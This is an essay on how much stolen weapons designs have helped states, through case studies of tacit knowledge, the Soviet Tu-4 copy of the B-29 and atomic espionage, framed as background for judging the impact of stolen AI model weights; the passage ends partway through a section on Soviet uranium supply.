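# Stolen Weapons Designs, Tacit Knowledge and Stolen AI Model Weights

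## What a stolen design contains and what it leaves out

States steal weapons designs and take apart captured weapons to get cheaply what a rival paid to develop. They have usually gained less than seemed likely. A thief may have every drawing of a weapon and still be unable to build it. Soviet engineers had whole American B-29 bombers to copy and still needed years to put their version, the Tu-4, into service. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in mid-1945 but did not explode their own until four years later.

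Artificial intelligence seems to break this pattern. Much of what a developer produces when it builds an AI model is a large file of numbers, the model's weights. A thief who copies that file and has suitable computers may have the model running the same day. If so, the history of stolen weapons could be a poor guide to how much the theft of an AI model would harm its owner. Much depends on whether the thief wants to run the model, use it at scale or build its successor. The terms for analyzing these differences come largely from research on how scientists copy one another's apparatus, in peacetime and mostly with the inventor's approval.

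### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, first drew attention to the knowledge that documents leave out. *The tacit dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example that he could cycle and swim but could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

*The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis 2013), an essay in the CIA's journal on intelligence, recounts that Polanyi feared governments would try to plan science, and that he argued much scientific knowledge was too personal for a state to possess. If a government cannot acquire its own scientists' skill by decree, it will also have trouble stealing the skill of another country's scientists.

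The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi turned Polanyi's remark into two definitions in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), and MacKenzie reprinted them in *Knowing Machines* (1996). **Explicit knowledge** is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. **Tacit knowledge** is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone do not convey it. They drew the distinction for an argument about nuclear weapons, but it applies to any craft that people learn by apprenticeship.

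"Has not" and "cannot" are very different obstacles for a thief. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, split tacit knowledge into five kinds that run from one to the other:

- tricks of the trade that an expert keeps back, or that a journal has no room to print;
- details that the expert does not think to mention and the newcomer does not think to ask about;
- things that one person can show another, or let him feel, but that words and pictures do not convey;
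- habits that matter although neither person knows that they matter;
- abilities such as forming a sentence in one's own language, which people exercise without knowing how.

A spy with access to laboratory notebooks could steal a fair amount of the first kind, but nobody can steal the last kind on paper. The kinds in between tend to become explicit as people work side by side and the science matures, so the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves.

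### Copying a laser, a measurement and a cyclotron

The classic case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and kept secret until early 1970. Other laboratories then set out to build their own, and the sociologist Harry Collins studied their attempts in *The TEA Set* (1974). The case was small and recent enough for him to interview members of every laboratory involved. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Laboratories could easily tell when they had succeeded, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

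The journals carried very good information on the laser's design, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), but everyone who worked from articles alone built something that looked like a laser and produced no beam. Those who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working laser.

One obstacle was the length of a wire. The circuit included a large, heavy capacitor, which a builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser failed. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one too. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but circuit diagrams don't record how long the wires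 should be.

Collins studied only a few laboratories and one device, and he did not claim that a visit guaranteed success. He stressed that knowledge passed on informally spreads unpredictably. But money, secrecy and scarce materials played little part in the case, so it is hard to attribute the result to them. Once somebody has worked out why the lead matters, though, they can explain it to everybody else in a single sentence.

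Sometimes even written instructions are not enough to reproduce a result. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported extremely high values, up to 400 million, for the "quality factor" of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. Before the summer of 1999, no laboratory outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the claim. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist worked in Glasgow for a week soon after, but neither visit produced a high value. The physicist returned in 1999, and after another week of work the Glasgow laboratory measured more than 100 million.

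Collins, who watched some of the work, lists small things the Glasgow group had been missing. The Russian hung the crystal on fine silk thread, where the Scots had used steel piano wire. He kept the thread very short and greased it with lard or by running it behind his ear. He also went on adjusting for days, where the Scots would have accepted a repeated reading after a morning. Some of this was already in the Russians' book, which recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread met the crystal. The book also had a drawing with a short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic. Readers could not learn from the book how much fat to use or how patient to be.

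Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for "at least some" of the twenty years. That caution is fair, because Western physicists also had little contact with Moscow during the Cold War and could not rule out that the Russians simply had better crystals. In July 1999, an Australian group reported that it had independently reproduced the result, using tungsten wire. Outsiders can therefore reinvent a skill that nobody has taught them, provided they believe the result is real and keep trying.

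Dennis describes a similar pattern with the cyclotron, the early atom-smashing machine that E. O. Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed until they had one of his students on hand. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it succeeded. Dennis also makes the stronger claim that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another at a distance. The claim that builders often failed without such help is safer, since he describes only one case in any detail.

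In weapons work the missing detail can be just as small. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had all the materials for their uranium centrifuges and plenty of information on how to build them, yet a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers worked out without help that the technicians needed fabric gloves, but they lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan estimates, probably some weeks in doing so.

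### Absorptive capacity

The laboratories that failed to get the laser working already worked on lasers. An outsider to the field would not have got as far as building a machine that looked right. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this difference in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper on why some firms gain more than others from research done elsewhere. **Absorptive capacity** is the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Cohen and Levinthal argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces results and also keeps the firm able to follow other people's research.

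A state with a stolen archive needs people who can pick out the pages that matter from several thousand, understand them, and act on them in a workshop. Each step draws on training that those people acquired earlier and for other reasons. Dennis points out that newcomers to the atomic bomb may have no experience of building one, but they need experience in the "precursor fields", from metallurgy and detonation to experimental physics. He gives the example of American physicists of the 1930s, many of whom had grown up building amateur radios and so could already solder, diagnose a faulty vacuum tube and read a circuit diagram before the war.

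Theft is therefore most useful to the countries that need it least, because only a country with strong industry and science of its own can use a stolen document to save time.

### Black-boxing

Manufacturers can also build skill into a product. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to study. In its early days, Dennis writes, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later standardized the process and built it into a machine that laboratories now buy. Laboratory staff need training on that model but need not have studied with the inventor. Particle accelerators have also become products, which a chip maker can order as industrial equipment.

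**Black-boxing** means building a skill into a product or instrument in this way, so that the user no longer needs the skill. Collins lists it as one of the ways difficult experiments become routine, and he calls the packaged version **turnkey**, meaning that the user can operate it on delivery without learning how it was made. The manufacturer still needs the skill, and a laboratory does not learn to design PCR machines by owning them. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that buying such equipment had removed the need for tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons work.

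### Weights, training, inference and harness

The claim that AI is different amounts to saying that a trained model arrives already black-boxed. Four terms are necessary to examine it.

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its **weights** are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine which output it computes from a given input. They hold what the model has learned and are stored in computer files.

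**Training** is the computation that sets the weights. The developer starts with roughly random weights. The computer then runs examples through the model, measures the error in each output, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

**Inference** means running the trained model to get outputs. A computer applies the weights, which no longer change, to a user's request and produces the answer piece by piece.

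A weights file does not include the **harness**, which is the software around the model. The harness gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to execute code, manages its context (the text it receives at each step), and runs it through long tasks.

A drawing of a bomb describes an object that somebody still has to make, while a weights file is much nearer to the object itself. The file also fits awkwardly into MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 definitions, because it copies as easily as any document but nobody can read it as a set of instructions. They counted tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines, which was reasonable when programmers often tried to write that knowledge out as rules. Training avoids this barrier by fitting the weights to examples of what people have written and done. The resulting file contains no account of how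 its makers produced it. That omission may hardly matter to a thief who wants only the outputs, but it could matter a great deal to one who wants to make the next model.

### The four inputs and the time saved

Dennis opens with an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon. The list does not include a stolen design. Adding information to the list and grouping the items gives the **four inputs** needed to use any stolen design: information, equipment and materials, skill, and organization. Dennis also lists money, but it matters here only for what it buys.

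| Input | For a nuclear weapon | For the TEA laser |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Designs, measurements, the knowledge that the thing works | Journal articles, a circuit diagram |
| Equipment and materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, a test site | Mirrors, a capacitor, an oscilloscope, detectors |
| Skill | Physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics | A feel for the layout, picked up in a working laboratory |
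| Organization | Institutions able to build and manage a very large construction project | One ordinary laboratory |

The inputs do not substitute for one another very well, and the slowest one usually determines when the weapon is finished. For example, a country might need three years to work out a design and five years to build the plants that make the material, with both done at the same time. If spies delivered the design on the first day, the country would still need five years, so the theft would save no time, though it might save money and worry. If the plants took only one year to build, the theft would save two years.

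**Time saved** is the estimated time to reach a capability without the theft, minus the time taken with it:

time saved = T(without theft) − T(with theft)

Both times are measured from the same starting date. Missing skill affects the second term. Dennis expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often early on, spend more on trial and error and finish later, though he doubts that this would stop it altogether. The result can even be negative if a stolen design leads its new owners to try an approach they are badly equipped to carry out.

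The checklist and the formula are this reference's own and don't come from the historians and sociologists above. The formula has a weakness that archival records can't fix. Historians can often date the second term to the day, but the first is always an estimate of how long a program that never took place would have taken. Small disagreements about that estimate become proportionally larger after the subtraction. If a country took four years with stolen help, and careful estimates of the unaided time range from five to seven years, the theft saved between one and three years.

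For AI, the time saved by theft has to be estimated separately for running the model, using it at scale and building its successor, because the same stolen file may save years on one and very little on another.

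## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. Its crew flew in pressurized compartments, its gunners aimed their guns by remote control, and it could carry 20,000 pounds of bombs. The program cost about $3 billion, more than the United States spent developing the first atomic bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union obtained three flyable B-29s without paying for them, and by 1947 it was flying a copy, the Tu-4.

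Soviet engineers had much more to work from than the laboratories that failed to build a TEA laser from journal articles, because they had a B-29 and could measure every wire in it. But they had no help from Boeing. The Tu-4 is therefore a good test of how far a finished object can replace the people who made it.

### Three stranded bombers

Stalin first tried to get B-29s openly. The Soviet Union asked for them three times under Lend-Lease, the American program for supplying allies with equipment. The United States sent fighters, transports and medium bombers but refused to send heavy bombers. By the spring of 1945, the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft but only about 32 usable four-engine bombers, all of them outdated and unreliable Pe-8s. These figures come from Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, a history by a museum curator who interviewed one of the Tu-4's engineers.

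On 29 July 1944, an American B-29 named Ramp Tramp had electrical trouble while returning from a raid on Manchuria and landed near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Two more B-29s, the General H. H. Arnold Special and Ding How, landed in November. A fourth crashed, and the Soviets used parts from the wreck. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and did not want a second war while fighting Germany, so it interned the crews and their aircraft. It later let the crews leave secretly through Iran but kept the bombers.

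Semyon Reidel, a Soviet navy pilot and engineer who knew English, had a few weeks to study Ramp Tramp. He and his technicians went through the aircraft with a dictionary, relabeled the switches, and read manuals found aboard the interned bombers. He flew it on 9 January 1945, less than six months after it had landed. A skilled pilot and a few technicians could work out how to use a captured B-29, but building another one would take more than 900 factories and institutes.

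### Taking the bomber apart

On 22 June 1945, the Soviet government formally launched a program to copy the B-29. Stalin gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, an aircraft designer he had jailed in the late 1930s on the absurd charge of helping the Germans design a fighter. Stalin cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already working on, Samolet 64 ("Airplane 64"). Duffy and Kandalov (1996) write in *Tupolev* that Tupolev asked for at least three years to make a copy. Stalin told him to have the first examples ready for an air parade in August 1947, just over two years away.

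The team gave each captured aircraft a different job. They took apart the General H. H. Arnold Special, grounded Ding How as a reference, and kept Ramp Tramp flying to measure its performance and train test crews. Every part of the dismantled aircraft then went through the same process:

1. Technicians numbered, photographed, measured and weighed the part, and recorded where it belonged.
2. Specialists worked out what material it consisted of.
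3. Draftsmen drew it, and the bureau sent the drawing to a factory.
4. The factory sent back a sample, and Tupolev's team compared its weight and test results with those of the American original.
5. If the sample fell short, the factory had to try again.

The B-29 had about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings of them. Some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organizations worked on the copy. They finished the design work in the first year and produced aircraft in the second, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on the Smithsonian's research.

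To avoid chasing hundreds of suppliers himself, Tupolev asked each ministry to name an official, often a deputy minister, who would have to explain any late or faulty parts to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. For every part on order, a dispatcher filled out four cards, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the other ministry involved and the factory. Tupolev also used two floors of his bureau to display the parts as they arrived, along with the deadlines and the names of the managers responsible. At the busiest times, some workers had one day off a month. Fear of arrest probably made people work faster, so the Tu-4's schedule is a poor guide to how long the same job would take in a freer country.

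Stalin insisted on an exact copy, which made it easier to coordinate the hundreds of organizations working on the bomber at once. If one factory made a pump heavier, another might have to strengthen the bracket that held it, and a third might have to save weight somewhere else. The American original gave them a common standard, so they could make parts that fitted together without consulting each other.

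### One sheet of aluminum

Soviet factories could not make even the B-29's standard aluminum skin to its exact thickness of 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm). Tupolev instead used sheet between 0.8 mm and 1.8 mm thick, according to Smithsonian magazine.

A sheet's weight is proportional to its thickness, so a panel 1.8 mm thick weighs about 13 percent more than the American one, which was 1.5875 mm thick. A panel 0.8 mm thick weighs about half as much, but it is also weaker. Using thick sheet everywhere would have added a lot of weight and cut the bomber's range, while using thin sheet everywhere would have made it unsafe. The engineers had to work out how much strength each aluminum part needed, and then decide whether a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet would do. Boeing's designers had already done these calculations, but the finished aircraft didn't include them.

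The result was very good. The Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29, and some areas of its structure were stronger.

Duffy and Kandalov, however, write that Tupolev kept the American measurements, even for the skin, and that some Soviet industries went on using inches for more than twenty years. Kandalov worked with Tupolev and his bureau for 54 years, so his version is not easy to dismiss. But Air & Space Forces Magazine agrees with the Smithsonian account that Soviet aluminum mills could not switch to American dimensions. Both versions may be partly right. Duffy and Kandalov point out that changing a wire's thickness alters both its weight and how much current it can carry, so the team had a good reason to keep American sizes for the wiring, even if it did not do so for the skin.

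### Engines, guns and tires

The Tu-4's engines were Soviet. Arkadiy Shvetsov, an engine designer, got Tupolev's permission not to copy the B-29's 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350, and produced the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK instead. He could draw on years of Soviet experience with engines licensed from Wright, an American company, which Soviet engineers had adapted many times. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that the cylinders of the Tu-4's engine resembled those of a Wright engine that Soviet factories had been making since the late 1930s.

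The licenses had given Soviet engineers absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge because of what they already knew. They understood Wright's way of building engines well enough to design one of similar power that suited their own factories. Soviet industry also had other relevant experience. By 1940, the country had the world's largest force of four-engine bombers, according to FAS's *Tu-4 BULL*. Tupolev's chief deputy on the project, Dmitry Markov, had worked on Soviet versions of an American Vultee aircraft.

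Stalin also allowed the team to replace the B-29's machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon. Replacing the radio was harder. The B-29's short-wave set was an old design, and the Soviet Union had better American sets in the B-25 bombers it had received under Lend-Lease. The air force agreed that the Tu-4 should have the better radio but, with Stalin's order in mind, would not consent until Tupolev's bureau promised that the newer set would meet all requirements.

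Soviet factories could not make tires as large as the B-29's, and better drawings would not have helped, so agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were harder to buy abroad because every new bomber would need them. Chemists had to identify each material and work out how to make it, and the rubber and plastics industries had to change their products to match.

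I. I. Toropov's team succeeded in copying the part of the B-29 that looked hardest, its remote-controlled gun system. The bomber's pressurized cabin ruled out large openings for guns, so its gunners sat behind clear plastic blisters and aimed turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Electrical circuits and simple computers linked the sights to the guns, and a gunner could take control of any turret he could aim. Western observers had thought this system was beyond Soviet ability, and the team's success surprised even Tupolev.

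The histories don't include results from gunnery trials, so it is hard to say how well the copy shot. Its success still makes some sense, because an engineer can trace a circuit wire by wire, however complicated it is, and then test the copy on a bench beside the original. Examining a finished tire reveals much less about how to make one.

### Legends of blind copying

The Tu-4's builders reproduced a repair patch on the B-29's fuselage and matched the colors of its interior paint. The claim that they also copied flak damage on the wings is an exaggeration, according to Smithsonian magazine. Many popular stories make the builders look like fools for copying such details. Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked closely with Tupolev, explained in a 1991 interview that they did it to protect themselves, because nobody wanted to give Beria's police a reason to say that Tupolev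 had ignored Stalin's instructions. The Tu-4's new engines, guns and radio support Kerber's explanation, since people who copied blindly would not have changed them.

Much of the inside story of the project depends on Kerber, who wrote an unofficial biography of Tupolev. It circulated in the Soviet underground press in the early 1970s and later appeared in English as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*. HistoryNet describes Tupolev as Kerber's friend and mentor, so it is not surprising that Kerber portrays him as a shrewd man who managed both Stalin and the police. Kerber's accounts of what people thought and said in private are hard to check.

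The Smithsonian researchers also had other sources, including newly declassified documents and interviews with other people. The identities of the captured aircraft and the date of the Tu-4's first flight are well established, and foreign observers saw the bombers over Moscow. The numbers of parts, drawings and factories are less certain, because the published accounts repeat them without explaining who counted what. Even Duffy and Kandalov, who had access to the Tupolev bureau, report four safe B-29 landings in one chapter and three landings and a crash in another.

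### First flight and early failures

The first Tu-4 left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947, and Nikolai Rybko first flew it on 19 May. On 3 August, three Tu-4s flew over the air show at Tushino, near Moscow. Western observers assumed that these were the three interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft, a passenger version called the Tu-70, flew over, and the observers realized that the Soviet Union was building its own.

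The new bomber had many faults. Engines overheated, propellers ran too fast, the de-icing system failed, and the landing gear often went wrong. One pilot had to land on his right main wheels because the rest of the gear would not extend fully. Another ordered his crew to jump after an engine caught fire. Nine of the eleven men had jumped when the fire went out, and he landed the plane safely. The reports of failures are more convincing than Duffy and Kandalov's account, which says the official tests passed without serious problems. The director of the Tupolev Museum told a panel in 2001 that the Soviet engines "caught on fire as well as the American ones", according to CBS News.

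His remark also shows why these failures are weak evidence that the Soviet engineers lacked tacit knowledge. The original B-29 was notorious for engine fires and propeller trouble, even though Boeing's own engineers had designed it. A new, complicated bomber was likely to have such problems whoever built it. The engines were also among the systems the Soviet team had chosen not to copy exactly, so their fires are poor evidence that the team misread the American original. The Kazan plant provides clearer evidence of missing skill, because it had to teach thousands of workers new techniques before it could build the bomber in quantity.

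The first twenty aircraft went into a test program. Tu-4s entered service in 1948, according to Ingenium, but were not fully operational until mid-1949, and crews had to work hard to master them. Duffy and Kandalov say the air force received its first deliveries in early 1949. By 1950, the Soviet Union had nine regiments of 32 Tu-4s each, and its factories eventually built about 850. The copies performed almost as well as the original, with a top speed of 570 km/h compared with the B-29's 576 km/h.

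### How long Boeing had taken

The official American dates suggest that having a finished aircraft to copy did not save the Soviet team a great deal of time compared with Boeing, which had to invent the B-29. *Development of the Boeing B-29*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, dates the start of development to late 1939 and the first flight to 21 September 1942. The Army signed the contract for the first prototypes on 6 September 1940, according to Nuclear Companion, a history site. An official history from Edwards Air Force Base says the contract was ready for approval at the end of August, which is consistent with that date.

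| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal start | 6 September 1940 | 22 June 1945 |
| First flight | 21 September 1942 | 19 May 1947 |
| Time from start to first flight | About 24½ months | About 23 months |
| In use | First combat raid, 5 June 1944 | Deliveries to the air force, early 1949 |
| Time from start to use | 45 months | 42 to 45 months |

The Soviet team therefore reached its first flight only about six weeks sooner than Boeing had, and took about as long as Boeing to deliver the bomber to its crews. The gap to first flight is larger if Boeing's work is counted from an earlier date. Boeing took 27 months counting from 27 June 1940, when the Army approved contracts for wind-tunnel models and mockups, and nearly three years counting from late 1939.

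The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet engineers. The first Tu-4 came off a production line, whereas the first B-29 to fly was a prototype, built before anyone had designed some of the bomber's key systems. Boeing could also draw on the richest industry in the world, while Soviet industry had just been through four years of invasion and was making many of these components for the first time. That inexperience also helps explain why the figures are so close, because the captured bombers spared Tupolev most of the design work, but his suppliers spent the time saved learning to make the parts.

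### Samolet 64 and the time saved

The time the Soviet Union saved by copying the B-29 depends on when it would otherwise have had a similar bomber. Samolet 64, the bomber that Stalin cancelled, is a better guide to that than Boeing's dates, which show only how long Boeing took.

Tupolev believed that Samolet 64 could beat the B-29 on range and payload. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, the official requirement for Samolet 64 was a range of 5,000 km with ten tonnes of bombs. The finished Tu-4 could fly about 4,900 km with five tonnes. But the Samolet 64 figures were only a target, and the aircraft never got past the mock-up stage. It was already late, and it lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Historians disagree about when work on it began, giving dates from September 1943 to January 1945.

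Tupolev's bureau could design an aircraft quickly, but its weak point was the components inside. In March 1940, while still prisoners, Tupolev and his staff began work on the Tu-2, a twin-engine bomber that flew within a year. Soviet factories then stopped making its engine, so Tupolev had to fit a different one, and the top speed fell from 635 km/h to 540 km/h.

The Tu-70 passenger aircraft is even better evidence. Markov's team designed a completely new fuselage for it, then added engines, a tail, landing gear and most of the wings from one of the captured B-29s. The Tu-70 flew on 27 November 1946, almost six months before the first Tu-4. So the team could design and build a new fuselage for American parts faster than Soviet industry could learn to copy those parts.

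Samolet 64 would have needed much of the same equipment as the Tu-4, including powerful engines, remote-controlled guns and pressurized cabins, so Soviet factories would have had to learn to make these in either case. The B-29s gave them working examples to measure and test against, which must have helped, and removed the risk that the whole design would turn out to be a mistake. But the factories still needed years to learn how to make the equipment.

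Nobody knows how long Samolet 64 would have taken, so any estimate of the time saved by copying is rough. The Tu-4 took about 3.6 years from the order to copy the B-29 to the first deliveries. Boeing needed 3.75 years to get from a prototype contract to combat. If Samolet 64 had taken that long, copying would have saved almost nothing. If it had taken 50 percent longer, copying would have saved about two years, and if it had taken twice as long, about four. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that, without the Tu-4, the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for "many years", which suggests a saving of about four years or more. A saving of about two years seems more likely, since Tupolev already had a preliminary design in 1945, but this is a guess and would be too low if the missing equipment had delayed Samolet 64 for longer.

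Those years were also worth less than they would have been in 1944. The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. Jet fighters were making propeller-driven bombers obsolete, as the loss of American B-29s over Korea soon confirmed. The Soviet air force was retiring its Tu-4s by 1954, about five years after they became fully operational.

### What Soviet industry learned

Stalin wanted a bomber, but Duffy and Kandalov write that he also saw the captured aircraft as a way to modernize the whole Soviet aviation industry. During the war, Soviet plants had used largely unskilled workers to build huge numbers of simple aircraft, including 33,000 Il-2 ground-attack planes, but had often struggled to mass-produce anything more complicated to the standard of the prototype.

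The copying program let designers demand more of their suppliers. Tupolev had to adapt his own designs to what the factories could make, as he had with the engines of the Tu-2, but for the B-29 copy the factories usually had to meet the requirements of the aircraft. When some suppliers lobbied for their own products or methods, Tupolev could show them the American part and tell them to match it, and they could not easily argue that it was impossible to make.

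Tupolev's bureau then used what it had learned to design its own bombers. At the end of 1948, it began work on the Tu-80, a lighter and improved version of the Tu-4 that flew a year later. The Tu-85, which first flew in January 1951, had much longer wings, a range of 12,000 km and a gun system developed from the B-29's. Tupolev based the Tu-95, a long-range turboprop bomber, on the Tu-85. Work on it began in early 1951, and it first flew about eighteen months later. The bureau had thus built a bomber very different from the B-29 within about six years of the Tu-4's first flight. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space program, also borrowed Tupolev's system of making a named official in each ministry responsible for that ministry's parts.

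The B-29 deserves only part of the credit for these changes. Smithsonian magazine says that Soviet technology stayed behind but now had a better base to build on, which fits the evidence better than Air & Space Forces Magazine's claim that the Tu-4 brought the entire Soviet aircraft industry into the modern age. Tupolev had been designing large metal aircraft long before 1944, and Samolet 64 would have forced factories to learn some of the same things. The Soviet Union also had other foreign help. Its first jet bomber, the Tu-12, flew in June 1947 on engines bought from Rolls-Royce in Britain.

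## How much spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb

Tupolev's engineers could take apart a B-29, but the physicists who built the first Soviet atomic bomb had no American bomb to examine. They worked from papers that spies had passed to Moscow from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the bomb. On 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, they exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians agree that the spies helped, but disagree about whether they saved the Soviet Union three years or hardly any time.

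To build an atomic bomb, a country has to produce the explosive material and design a weapon that uses it. The material can be enriched uranium, which large plants make by separating a rare form of uranium from the common one, or plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors fueled with uranium. Producing these materials took most of the effort in the Manhattan Project, and spies could supply only information about how to do it.

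### What the spies delivered

Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, whose book *Spies* (2009) draws on notes from the KGB's archives, put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees supplied it.

Two of the spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, mattered most. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined its atomic research, and then moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both men acted mainly from conviction. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, when Fuchs's courier offered him $1,500, he "turned it down cold", although he later took some money. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in a British prison. The United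 States never prosecuted Hall, because its evidence came from Soviet cables and it did not want to admit it could read them.

The stolen material fell into a few categories:

- the design of the plutonium bomb, which Fuchs and Hall each supplied;
- reports on ways of enriching uranium, also from both men;
- plans of the American enrichment works at Oak Ridge, from an engineer named Russell McNutt;
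- data on a Canadian reactor, from the British physicist Alan Nunn May;
- a few samples, including less than a thousandth of a gram of enriched uranium from May and a bomb component from David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos.

The first intelligence reports arrived well before the bomb existed. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became scientific director of the Soviet program, began studying them in late 1942. He read more than 200 reports on almost every part of the American project, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

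### Two copies of the same design

According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Stalin at first dismissed reports of British and German atomic research as disinformation meant to draw scarce Soviet resources away from the war. The leaders of the bomb program had a more personal reason to worry about false information, because they had grounds to think Stalin would have them executed if the first test failed.

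Having the design from both Fuchs and Hall made deception much less likely, because American counterintelligence would have had to plant the same false design on two separate spies. Comparing the two versions could also reveal a copying error by either man. A match could not prove that the design would work, because both men took it from Los Alamos, which might have made a mistake. The successful test in New Mexico and the explosion over Nagasaki showed that it did. Soviet engineers still had to find out whether parts they made from their own materials would behave the same way.

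Beria, who had frightened Tupolev's suppliers into meeting their deadlines, controlled both the scientists and the intelligence. A decree of 20 August 1945 made him chairman of the committee that ran the bomb program and put him in charge of all spying on atomic weapons. The next month, the committee created Bureau No. 2 to translate and process the foreign papers. The bureau was led by Pavel Sudoplatov, a secret police general, and reported directly to Beria.

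Beria could therefore compare what his physicists told him with what the Americans had done. If the physicists proposed a method that was not in the stolen papers, or got a different figure, he could make them explain why. It is unclear how often he did this, but Shamberg writes that senior officials repeatedly showed that they did not completely trust the physicists' advice.

Peter Kapitsa, a world-famous physicist on the committee, complained to Stalin about this attitude in November 1945. He compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa also wanted Soviet scientists to find their own way to a bomb, but Stalin had decided to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. Kapitsa lost his seat on the committee within weeks and control of his institute the following year.

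The physicists had their own reasons to check the stolen figures, since a spy might have misread a number and they could not simply ask him. Michael Gordin describes in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) how they checked and rechecked the data and adapted them to Soviet conditions.

Secrecy also hid where ideas came from. Nikolaus Riehl, a German uranium specialist working for the program, adopted a better production method after a Soviet scientist suggested it without naming his source. Riehl assumed the idea came from spies, but according to other accounts, a Soviet institute had already tried the method in 1944. If Riehl could not tell, historians probably can't cleanly credit every improvement to either spies or scientists.

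### The Smyth Report

The American government published some of the most useful information itself. Within a week of Hiroshima, it released the physicist Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, now better known as the Smyth Report. Officials believed the public in a democracy ought to know about the bomb, and the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. A single authorized account would also make clear to tens of thousands of former employees what they still had to keep secret.

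General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical details, which the report left out. His critics thought even a general outline would save a rival time. Gordin sides mostly with the critics. He writes that Soviet managers used the report as a guide to the possible methods, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they drafted into the program. Stolen papers could not serve as a textbook, because Beria could let very few people read them.

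Riehl's group read about a faster way to purify uranium in a Russian translation of the report. Two of his colleagues worked out the details, and the process was ready by June 1946. The report helped much less with the bomb itself. It contained little about the plutonium weapon, as Dennis notes, so designers still depended on Fuchs and Hall for that information.

Any estimate of the time that spying saved has to compare the actual Soviet program with one that had no spies but did have the Smyth Report and the news from Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would have had the report without spying. It would also have known from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work, which *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) calls an "incalculable advantage".

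### Three hundred tons of uranium

In May 1945, Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Its first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for producing plutonium would need 150 tons. Soviet mining had started in 1943 with a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, fueling both reactors would have taken about half a century.

Meanwhile, the United States and Britain were buying control of the world's best uranium deposits. High-grade ore was at least 50 percent uranium, according to Steury, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent.

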